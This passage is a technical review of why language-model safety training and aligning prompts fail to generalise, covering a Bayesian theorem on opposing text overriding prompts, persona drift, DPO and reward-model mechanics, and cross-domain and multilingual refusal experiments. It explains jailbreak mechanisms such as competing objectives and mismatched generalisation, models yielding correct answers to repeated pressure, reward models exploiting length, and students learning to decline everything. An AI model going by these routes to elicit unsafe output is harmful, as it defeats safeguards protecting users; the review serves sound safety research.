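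Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ill-behaved component has a prior weight of 0.001, so the log odds of bad behaviour start at −6.9, and that each opposing sentence adds 0.5 nats. The odds become even after about 14 sentences (6.9/0.5). An aligning prompt worth 6 nats lowers the starting point to −12.9 and raises that number to about 26.

| Opposing sentences | Weight of bad component, no aligning prompt | With aligning prompt |
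|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| 7 | 3.2% | 0.008% |
| 14 | 52% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 96% | 5.2% |
| 26 | 99.8% | 52% |
| 32 | 99.99% | 96% |

The prompt delays the change by 12 sentences but does not make it more gradual. A developer who tested this imaginary model with 14 opposing sentences would find it almost perfectly safe and might not suspect that 12 more would make bad behaviour as likely as good.

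In a conversation, the model's own replies also count as evidence. A refusal is typical of the well-behaved component, so it shifts the odds back toward that component, and the user's messages have to outweigh the refusals as well as the original prompt. The same reasoning implies that one bad reply makes another more likely.

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. For agreeableness, they compared Llama-2-13B-chat with a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable. Across their experiments, they estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20 nats per sentence. Bad behaviour was therefore much rarer than in the example above, but each opposing sentence had a much larger effect. For agreeableness, their estimates implied a change in behaviour after about three sentences, close to what they observed. A default aligning prompt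 delayed the change by about one sentence.

β was about a fifth as large for the base version of the model. Preference training may therefore make bad behaviour less likely at first but easier to bring out with opposing text. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, and results on agreeableness in a 2023 model may not apply to how current models refuse dangerous requests.

### Are real models mixtures of this kind?

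Any model's distribution can be divided into a better-behaved part and a worse-behaved one. The proof makes the stronger assumption that the worse part behaves badly after every prompt and never becomes hard to distinguish from the better part. A language model gives some small probability to almost any sentence, including bad ones, but this does not mean it has a component that would keep producing bad sentences. The claim in the paper's abstract that prompts can bring out any behaviour with a finite probability is therefore broader than the proof supports.

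Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) also report direct evidence against the Bayesian account in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* When the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of its future predictions over the examples it expects to see next. The language models violated this property in three experiments, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. Dai and Patel found that reordering the same demonstrations changed Gemma's compliance by about 35 points, which also counts against the simplest version of the account, in which each example contributes the same evidence regardless of its position.

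In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) reached a milder conclusion. They fitted a Bayesian formula and three rival formulas to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families. The average errors were nearly identical, at 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the others. They do not claim that language models are Bayesian learners. The Bayesian account is probably best treated as an approximation that gets the general shape right, which is enough reason to take the theorem seriously but not to trust its exact sentence counts.

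Evidence may also accumulate more slowly than in the worked example. Bigelow and colleagues found that total evidence grew roughly as the number of examples raised to a power below 1. If opposing evidence in the example grew as 0.5 × N^0.75 for N sentences, the odds would become even after about 33 sentences without the aligning prompt and about 76 with it. With slower accumulation, the same prompt protects against considerably more opposing text, though still a finite amount.

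The conclusion fails only if the total evidence from opposing text has a ceiling. If each opposing sentence were worth 10% less than the one before, starting at 0.5 nats, the total could never exceed 5 nats, short of the 6.9 needed. Experiments with 128 short examples cannot rule out such a ceiling in much longer contexts.

Training could also remove the ill-behaved component altogether, in which case α is zero and the theorem does not apply. Arora and colleagues examined this by training small models on five artificial patterns of text, then training them further to favour one. A little supervised fine-tuning mainly lowered the prior weight of the other four patterns. More fine-tuning also damaged the models' knowledge of those patterns, though larger models needed more training before this happened. DPO changed the models' knowledge of the patterns more than supervised fine-tuning did,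 but it also damaged their knowledge of the favoured one.

In a real model the change looked shallower. When Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, tuning had lowered the prior weight of unsafe behaviour but had not stopped the model from picking it up from context. They suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with initial training, to do more. The result covers one fairly small model from 2024, so it shows only that ordinary tuning can leave the unsafe component in place. Research on deliberate attacks is consistent with this result, since attackers have repeatedly got past both aligning prompts and safety training, often with longer inputs.

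### Long stretches of ordinary text

In the Bayesian account, ordinary text should not weaken an aligning prompt. If a recipe is equally likely under both components, a hundred recipes add no evidence, and a prompt that provides 6 nats of evidence still provides 6 nats after them. If attention is diluted, the prompt should instead lose influence gradually as the context grows. Rivasseau (2025) points out in *LLM Reinforcement in Context* that a system prompt's share of the context approaches zero as the context grows, but assumes without testing that the prompt's influence falls with its share.

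In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user stated a rule about the form or style of the answers, such as avoiding pronouns, then asked everyday questions without mentioning the rule again. Across 11 models, average accuracy in following the rule fell by 26% between the first turn and the 50th. It fell by 38% when the user gave three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user gave them one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule.

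When the user replaced the rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its initial level, then usually declined faster than before. The models could evidently still follow a new rule late in a conversation, so the age of the rule mattered more than the length of the conversation. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the decline, since *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) describes models that can repeat their constraints when asked and still break them.

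These results are hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account unless some of the ordinary text was not neutral. Each time a model broke a rule, its reply stayed in the conversation as an example of an assistant ignoring it. Early lapses could therefore have made later ones more likely, even though the user never opposed the rule. Rerunning the test with every lapse corrected in the conversation history would separate this effect from dilution.

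Random text is closer to neutral. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, though the paper gives the new rate as about 10% in one place and about half the original in another. Neither account predicts that refusal rates would rise for some models and fall for others.

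Some of these changes had little to do with safety. Grok's performance on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate did not mean it was carrying out more harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. If a safety test reports only refusals, readers could think a model is being careful when it is confused.

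The subject of a conversation can matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the usual assistant character in Qwen 3 32B, with GPT-5 playing the user. The model stayed within the normal range in conversations about coding and writing. It drifted well outside that range in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness, even though the user was not trying to cause this. Diluted attention alone does not explain why some subjects affect the model so much more than others. A long, distressed conversation may resemble training text in which the other speaker is not a professional assistant, and so act as evidence that the model should play a different character.

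Drift can also begin early. Li and colleagues (2024), cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they suspected that attention to the system prompt was decaying. They proposed increasing the model's attention to that prompt as it writes. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried several versions of this remedy on tests of system prompts and saw little improvement, which suggests that lost attention was not the main problem in those tests.

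Commercial systems have had similar trouble. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The post concerned users in distress, not people trying to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI later reported over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

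In May 2026, OpenAI reported that further updates had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The tests were deliberately difficult and the company gave no starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures how often the model still fails. The improvements suggest that responses become less safe over a long conversation partly because of a gap in training, which developers can reduce.

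### Instructions that conflict

An instruction hierarchy specifies which instruction a model should prioritize when a user directly contradicts the system prompt. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following this hierarchy from instruction following, which is the ability to carry out an instruction at all. A model can fail to obey its system prompt because it prioritizes the user's instruction or because it can't carry out the system prompt's instruction.

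Mu and colleagues found failures even without a conflict. They added between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, and the success rates of all five models approached zero as the number of rules grew. Real system prompts in their collection averaged 5.1 rules. Adding aligning text therefore does not necessarily increase protection, although in the theorem every additional sentence helps.

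Another test used 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract models from their system prompts. Adding examples made the model more likely to abandon its system prompt when they were separate turns in which the assistant appeared to have already done the other task, but not when they were all in one user message. The amount of text was similar, so dilution cannot account for the difference. The difference fits the Bayesian account well, because earlier turns are stronger evidence of how this particular assistant behaves. The result comes from a single fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B.

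Repeated disagreement can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), a simulated user suggested a wrong answer to a medical question at each turn. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower for Llama 3 70B, and 40 to 60 points lower for Qwen 3 32B, than when each model was given the whole question at once.

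The paper explains this as a chance of switching at each turn that compounds over the conversation. With a 5% chance per turn, about 40% of answers would have changed after ten turns. In the worked example, by contrast, the behaviour barely changes for many sentences and then changes quickly. A short test would reveal some of the weakness if the compounding account is right, but it might reveal none if the Bayesian account is right.

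Models also differ in whether they give the system prompt priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting and wording. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others were unaffected by which instruction was in the system prompt. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity showed which instruction it would follow, and altering that activity raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The conflicts did not involve safety, so a model that lets users override its formatting rules might still refuse a dangerous request.

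Training can strengthen the effect of the same system prompt. Mu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples based on real system prompts, including DPO pairs in which the dispreferred answer often broke a rule. The trained model outperformed GPT-4o-mini on all their tests of following system prompts. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5-Mini which instructions to prioritise. Its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Some of the benchmarks differed from the training data, so the model had learned more than how to resolve particular conflicts. In the worked example, such training would make the aligning prompt worth more than 6 nats, perhaps many more, but its protection would still be limited.

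### Repeating the prompt

The finite limit applies to an aligning prompt that a developer gives only once, at the start. If the developer repeats the prompt, its protection can grow with the conversation. In the worked example, a reminder that contributes 2 nats after every four opposing sentences would cancel them exactly, and the odds would never become even. Rivasseau points out that repetition also limits dilution, since a 50-token reminder every 1,000 tokens keeps aligning text at about 5% of the context or more, however long the context becomes. Both calculations assume that the hundredth reminder has as much effect as the first, which is doubtful because a model can learn to expect a repeated sentence.

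Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (*Drift No More?*, 2025) tested reminders in simulated shopping and airline conversations in which the models played customers with a goal. They measured how far each model's predictions diverged from GPT-4.1's. Even without reminders, the divergence levelled off instead of growing. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the estimated level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6, and a judge rated the replies as closer to the goal. In some cases the drift resumed after a reminder. Divergence can also level off while still too high, and these conversations were much shorter than the 50 turns over which Canaverde and colleagues saw accuracy keep falling.

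Anthropic tried something similar in September and October 2025. During long conversations, it added reminders for its Claude chatbot to stay objective and watch for signs of emotional dependence. Users complained that the reminders abruptly returned Claude to its standard personality. Rivasseau takes the complaints as a sign that the method works. The complaints suggest that the reminders changed Claude's manner, but showing that they made it safer would require comparing its answers to risky requests with and without the reminders.

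## How well does preference training carry over to new subjects?

An aligning prompt competes with the text that follows it for influence on the model's output. Preference training changes the model's weights instead, so it takes up no room in the context. But preference data cover only some subjects, and users will ask about others. Training optimizes the model only on the subjects in the data, so any improvement on other subjects is a by-product.

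### What DPO controls

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss that DPO training makes as small as possible:

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(yʷ | x) / π₀(yʷ | x)) − β log(π(yˡ | x) / π₀(yˡ | x)))].

Here x is a prompt, yʷ is the preferred response and yˡ is the dispreferred one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. E is the average over the stored examples. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model near its starting point, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the dispreferred one.

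In the request about hurting a colleague, the preferred response is a polite refusal and the dispreferred one is a list of ways to do harm. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49 if training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the list a tenth as likely. It falls to the same value if the refusal becomes half as likely and the list 1/200 as likely. In the second case, the probability lost by both responses goes to responses outside the data, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those are safe.

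Prompts raise the same problem, because every term in the DPO loss uses a stored prompt. A model trained only on requests about cybercrime gets no direct correction for its answers about violence, which change only because the same weights produce them. Rafailov and colleagues show that the pairs a model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update. Updates therefore shrink as the model learns to rank the stored pairs correctly, however it behaves on other requests. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises out of distribution.

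### How a reward model can misjudge

Developers train RLHF's reward model, r, on stored pairs with a similar loss, −E[log σ(r(x, yʷ) − r(x, yˡ))]. This loss falls as r scores the preferred responses further above the dispreferred ones, whatever feature of the text r uses to tell them apart. This may limit RLHF's apparent advantage here, which is that r also scores responses that are not in the data.

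If the safer response in a set of pairs about cybercrime is usually the shorter one, a reward model could order most pairs correctly by scoring short answers higher. On a question about violence, it might then score three lines of instructions above a long, careful refusal, and reinforcement learning would make such instructions more common. Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty for moving away from the starting model matters partly because it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model is accurate.

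Reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a model that chose the better response in 72.3% of familiar pairs. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered this to 65.69%, while translating the prompts lowered it only to 70.29%. Since guessing would give 50%, the random words removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance. A model trained with DPO also works as a reward model, because β log(π / π₀) scores any response. According to the survey, these implicit reward models generalise less well than separate ones when another model wrote the responses, with accuracy dropping by up to 7%.

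A change of wording and a change of subject may cause different errors. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests them separately. It trains implicit and explicit reward models on general chat, then tests them on paraphrases and translations of familiar responses and, separately, on mathematics and code. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones. These models could do well on data like their training data and still fail on other preference datasets. The paper gives evidence that the training shifts a model towards features specific to the source data.

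In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the generalisation error of an RLHF model that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and feature coverage, which means roughly that the data cover all the features the reward depends on. Feature coverage may well fail on a new subject.

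### Three changes of subject

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) is an early comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. RLHF generalised better to new inputs, especially when the shift was large, but its outputs were less varied. The study predates most of the preference objectives now in use.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared five training objectives on the same shifts in subject. The January 2026 version of their study covered two shifts, and a later revision added the safety test whose untuned scores appeared earlier. In the first shift, models learned to summarise informal Reddit posts and then summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the second, they learned from answers on the forum AskEngineers and then answered cooking questions from AskCulinary. In the safety test, they trained on requests about cybercrime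 and then responded to requests about violence and physical harm.

The models were the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Most runs started with supervised fine-tuning and continued with one of the five objectives. KTO trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred response, adds a penalty on the odds of the dispreferred one, and needs no frozen copy of the model. DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which train on stored responses. PPO and GRPO are online reinforcement learning methods, in which a reward model scores new responses from the model being trained. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt.

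For summaries and forum answers, GPT-5-nano compared the model's text with a human's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the model won. These are the summary results when all the training data came from Reddit:

| Training | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | Gap | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | 41.78 | 39.14 | 2.64 |
| Supervised only | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 43.09 | 39.04 | 4.05 |
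| Supervised + DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 40.74 | 41.70 | −0.96 |
| Supervised + KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 40.88 | 39.64 | 1.24 |
| Supervised + ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 67.27 | 54.00 | 13.27 |
| Supervised + PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 48.21 | 41.70 | 6.51 |
| Supervised + GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 51.10 | 42.80 | 8.30 |

Most of Llama's 31.78-point gap between Reddit posts and news after DPO existed before training, since the untuned model already had a gap of 29.01. The two stages of training together raised its score by 44.90 points on Reddit posts and 42.13 on news, widening the gap by less than 3 points. The DPO stage alone added 30.30 and 22.02 points, so nearly three quarters of its improvement carried over to news.

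The two win rates are not quite comparable. On Reddit the model has to beat a casual summary of a post, while on news it has to beat published highlights, which may be harder. Part of the original gap may therefore come from this difference rather than from the model's ability.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the source domain and that GRPO prevents this. For Llama, GRPO's gap between Reddit posts (the source) and news articles (the target) is about an eighth of DPO's, but this is because GRPO did worse on the source. DPO is 27 points ahead on Reddit posts, while the two methods are almost level on news, at 58.78 and 58.09. The criticism of offline methods applies better to ORPO, which left Llama slightly worse on news than supervised training alone.

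Oddly, PPO training lowered Llama's score by 15 points on the Reddit posts it was training on and raised it by almost 24 on news. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO's instability, which they say made the model forget what it had learned about Reddit posts. Forgetting could explain the loss but not the gain. The news score is only about a point above GRPO's, so the negative gap is not a sign of unusually good generalisation.

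OLMo's small gaps are even less informative. DPO barely changed its scores, so there was no improvement to carry over. When the supervised stage used news as well as Reddit posts, OLMo scored 87.78 on Reddit and 66.90 on news after DPO. The gap was 20.88, but this model scored 25 points higher on news summaries than the one with a gap of −0.96, so choosing the model with the smallest gap would have been a mistake.

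Including news articles in the supervised stage also helped Llama, even though they had no preference labels. Supervised training on both kinds of text reached 61.56 on Reddit and 57.31 on news, a gap of 4.25, and DPO on Reddit preferences then raised the news score to 68.50. The order of the stages also mattered. Supervised training on news followed by DPO on Reddit pairs gave Llama 67.83 on Reddit and 56.82 on news, while adding a supervised stage on Reddit posts between the two raised those scores to 91.88 and 65.56. This fits Rafailov and colleagues' recommendation that the starting model for DPO should already write responses like those in the preference data.

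### Engineers' answers to cooking questions

The second shift appears to cause hardly any trouble. These are the scores for training on engineering questions only, with the engineering score first and the cooking score second:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.59 / 61.37 | 60.67 / 57.34 |
| Supervised only | 60.74 / 60.08 | 61.30 / 64.35 |
| Supervised + DPO | 60.73 / 61.45 | 60.25 / 57.53 |
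| Supervised + KTO | 61.03 / 58.95 | 62.70 / 58.55 |
| Supervised + ORPO | 54.14 / 58.34 | 53.34 / 48.08 |
| Supervised + PPO | 55.10 / 58.05 | 60.98 / 58.15 |
| Supervised + GRPO | 54.89 / 62.00 | 61.45 / 58.30 |

All the gaps lie between −8 and 6, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that helpfulness transfers more easily than the style of a news summary. But the gaps may also be small because the experiment had little new behaviour to transfer. In the table, preference training rarely improved the engineering scores over supervised training alone.

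The judge's scores also did not reflect a difference in how the models answered cooking questions. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, Llama trained with DPO on engineering answers wrote about burning juices, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. A version whose supervised training included cooking answers wrote about stock and gravy. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a judge instructed to look for a professional culinary manner and penalise engineering jargon. The first version's score fell by 3.83 points and the second's rose by 2.14. A gap near zero can therefore mean that the judge's criteria leave out whatever changed. The ordinary judge was acceptable by the usual standard, agreeing with human annotators 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

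### From cybercrime to violence

The safety test produced the widest differences between objectives. These are OLMo's percentages of unflagged responses after training on cybercrime alone, where "direct" means without a supervised stage:

| Training | Cybercrime | Violence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.94 | 48.22 | −12.28 |
| Supervised + ORPO | 47.66 | 41.88 | 5.78 |
| Supervised + GRPO | 46.34 | 46.63 | −0.29 |
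| Supervised + KTO | 65.74 | 61.56 | 4.18 |
| Direct DPO | 55.20 | 58.12 | −2.92 |
| Direct KTO | 74.52 | 76.49 | −1.97 |

ORPO and GRPO made OLMo safer on cybercrime and slightly less safe on violence. GRPO's gap between the two subjects is almost zero, but only because the model gained 10 points on cybercrime and lost a little on violence. By contrast, training hardly changed the model in one PPO run, although the gap looks excellent. After supervised training on both subjects, that run scored 36.60 and 49.54, a gap of −12.94, compared with −12.28 for the untuned model.

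Karouzos and colleagues report that supervised training on cybercrime brought violence scores to between 39 and 42, and take this to confirm that learning to refuse one kind of harm does not transfer to the other. This conclusion is too strong, because most of these models had not learned to refuse cybercrime requests either. Llama with GRPO scored 43.90 on cybercrime and 39.50 on violence, so more than half of its responses were unsafe even on cybercrime, the subject it was trained on. Similarly, Halloran's preference training on tool requests never raised refusals of similar requests above 47%.

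The data, which come from PKU-SafeRLHF, are a likely cause. Kumar and colleagues found that most of the preferred responses in that dataset are unsafe, so a model that imitates them in a supervised stage will probably learn to give unsafe answers.

Direct KTO, which skips the supervised stage, did much better. It raised OLMo's cybercrime score by 38.58 points and its violence score by 28.27, so again about three quarters of the gain carried over. Llama reached 70.50 on violence with direct KTO but only 35.50 when supervised training came first. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO benefits from its separate labels for desirable and undesirable responses. But these labels come from the same relative comparisons that DPO uses, so it is unclear why they would work so much better. The result does show that preference training can carry over from one kind of harm to another when it has worked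 on the first.

### Labels from a teacher model

Pseudo-labelling uses a stronger model to create preference data when a developer has plenty of requests from a new domain but no human preferences for them. Karouzos and colleagues had a teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write three responses to each target-domain prompt. They labelled each of these as preferred over the response already in the dataset, without checking each pair, and used the new pairs for both stages of training. For the safety test, they prompted the teacher to decline harmful requests and offer safe alternatives, so the method can also turn prompt-based alignment into training data.

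Llama scored 83.37 on news after supervised training on the teacher's news summaries, the best result of any method, compared with 36.07 after ordinary training on Reddit. OLMo reached 72.26 with DPO. On cooking questions, most of Llama's scores rose from about 60 to between 72 and 76. In the safety test, Llama scored above 95 on violence and above 99 on cybercrime with every objective except PPO.

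Some of this may reflect the judge's preference for the teacher's style. In a check of 200 synthetic pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's text to the human's 96.5% of the time for news and 97.5% for cooking. The same model then judged the students, which had learned to write like the teacher. The safety scores do not have this problem because they come from a separate moderation tool.

Better labels and a better match of subject could both explain the improvement. To separate them, Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher label the Reddit posts. These are Llama's scores, with Reddit first and news second:

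| Training data | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, original | 59.57 / 36.07 | 89.87 / 58.09 |
| Reddit, teacher's | 72.41 / 44.15 | 90.52 / 62.88 |
| News, teacher's | 95.70 / 83.37 | 95.79 / 78.50 |

The teacher's labels for Reddit raised the news scores by only 8.08 and 4.79 points, whereas its labels for news raised them much further. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from matching the domain, but the teacher's news summaries also produced a better model for Reddit posts than its Reddit summaries did, by 23 points with supervised training. Something else about the news examples must therefore have helped on both subjects. Their advantage was 39 points on news and 23 on Reddit, so by rough subtraction the match itself was worth about 16 points, though scores so close to 100 make this estimate unreliable.

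Supervised training still reached 92.75 on Reddit and 83.68 on news with a tenth of the synthetic news data, so quantity is not the explanation. The full collection held 287,000 articles, however, so a tenth is still many examples, and this result does not mean that a handful would be enough.

### Generalisation or added coverage?

The news score after pseudo-labelling does not measure generalisation to a new subject, because the developer had already collected news articles and trained the model on them. This is equivalent to adding the missing examples to a demonstration store, and it requires knowing in advance which subject users will bring up. That requirement is reasonable for a company moving a summariser from one kind of document to another, but it is a serious limitation for safety, since the worst failures may come from requests that nobody thought to collect.

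The scores on the original source domain are better evidence of generalisation. Models trained on pseudo-labelled data saw only prompts from the target domain, violence, so cybercrime was now the unfamiliar subject. Llama with GRPO scored 99.80 on cybercrime and 95.60 on violence, and OLMo with supervised training alone scored 99.78 and 95.64. Training on clear refusals of violent requests evidently carried over to cybercrime, whereas training on the original cybercrime data had mostly failed to carry over to violence. The quality of the answers probably matters a great deal, but Karouzos and colleagues did not have the teacher label the cybercrime requests, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the subject.

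Another possible explanation is that the student learned to decline everything. All the teacher's safety examples came from requests about violence and physical harm, and the teacher was instructed to decline anything dangerous. Because the test contained no harmless requests, it cannot distinguish a student that recognises harm from one that declines every request, which could also get a nearly perfect score.

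The news summaries show how closely student models can copy a teacher. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama write 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured semantic diversity, defined as 1 minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings. Diversity was 0.46 after supervised training on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO. With pseudo-labelling, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for supervised training and the three offline objectives, but only to 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. Faithful summaries of the same article should be somewhat alike, but diversity was still 0.30 after supervised training on the original news summaries, so the news format accounts for only part of the drop.

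Summaries of articles on food trends, a Greek island and football rules all began with "The article discusses" and went on to say what the author argues or describes. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed this pattern, close to the teacher's 10.5%, compared with 0.2% of human summaries. Each summary read well by itself, and the judge saw them one at a time, so the repetition would not have lowered their scores. A safety model with the same tendency might answer every worrying request with one stock refusal, though the researchers measured diversity only for summaries.

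Even with good synthetic data, the objective used after supervised training can also lower a model's scores. Adding DPO after the supervised stage reduced OLMo's score from 99.78 to 74.52 on cybercrime and from 95.64 to 63.14 on violence. KTO and ORPO kept both scores above 95, and DPO did not cause a similar drop in Llama. One possible cause is that DPO's loss can improve even when the teacher's refusals become less likely, as long as the probability of the dispreferred responses falls further. Confirming this would require the probabilities of both responses before and after DPO training.

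Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the adaptation data matter more than the objective, but this may depend on how long training lasts. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that models trained with different objectives were similarly resistant to attack after a little fine-tuning, but differed greatly after more. With longer training, supervised and preference-based tuning made models more capable but also easier to attack, while ORPO and a penalty for drifting from the starting model substantially reduced this vulnerability. ORPO was among the weaker objectives in the cybercrime test, so an objective that preserves a model's existing safeguards may not be the best one for teaching it new safeguards.

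## What happens with unfamiliar languages, tool use and borderline requests?

When preference training works for one kind of harm, much of the improvement can carry over to another. But a change of subject is a fairly mild shift, since the user still asks a question in English and the model still writes an answer. People also write in other languages, paste text in odd formats, and give models long tasks that involve tools. Some ask legitimate questions that sound like requests for help with a crime.

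### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two influential explanations of why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and some requests make these aims conflict. The model may then comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model learns many languages, formats and kinds of task in its initial training, but safety examples cover only a small part of these. Outside that part, the model may be able to comply with a harmful request without having learned to refuse it.

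Wei and colleagues designed inputs to exploit the two weaknesses and got past the safeguards of leading models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried. These included all 32 taken from the developers' own safety testing. The models are long out of date, but the argument about scale still matters. A larger model learns more abilities from its initial training, so the mismatch may grow unless safety training broadens too. Wei and colleagues argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

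Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives can be hard to tell apart. If a model refuses a request in English but complies with it in Slovenian, mismatched generalisation is the natural explanation. Competing objectives seem more likely when a model can explain why an action is harmful and then takes it anyway. But safety training might have taught that model to give good answers about harm without teaching it to act on them, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

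### Training refusals in one language

Language is a useful test because it can change while the kinds of harm stay the same. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal, labeled as preferred, and a harmful answer, labeled as dispreferred. The same 14 categories of harm appear in every language.

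The experiments started from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B that other developers had altered to stop them refusing, by removing a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. These models were then trained with DPO on different selections of languages. The test had 1,400 requests per language, and automated judges decided whether each answer was harmful.

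The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer. The high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Version | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
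| Meta's released model | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |
| Refusals removed | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| Trained on English only | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Trained on the six high-resource languages | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| Trained on all except English | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| Trained on all 12 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

Most of the effect of training the 70B model only in English carried over to the low-resource languages, where the average rate of harmful answers fell from 68.69% to 9.06%. But the model still gave harmful answers to 13.54% of requests in Slovak and 19.80% in Slovenian, compared with 0.05% in English. Training on all 12 languages lowered the rates to 0.71% in Slovak and 1.47% in Slovenian.

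The 12-language set was also 12 times as large, with 34,668 examples against 2,889, so quantity may explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a model trained on 17,334 examples from the six high-resource languages still gave harmful answers to 5.18% of low-resource requests. Training on 34,668 English examples would show how much of the difference comes from quantity.

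The 8B model, by contrast, was safer in low-resource languages after English-only training than after training on all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the 12-language set gave the lowest rates for both models, but their own averages for the 8B model contradict this.

The likely reason is that the smaller model often stopped answering in the user's language. After English-only training, the share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A model that switches to English can use the refusals it learned in English. This prevents harm, but someone who writes in Slovak may get a reply they can't read.

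Transfer between languages was also uneven. In separate runs with the 8B model, the rate of harmful answers was 6.16% in Latvian after training on English alone, and 35% in English after training on Latvian alone. Transfer was stronger between related languages. After training on Spanish, the rate was 1.93% in Portuguese and 23.75% in Latvian.

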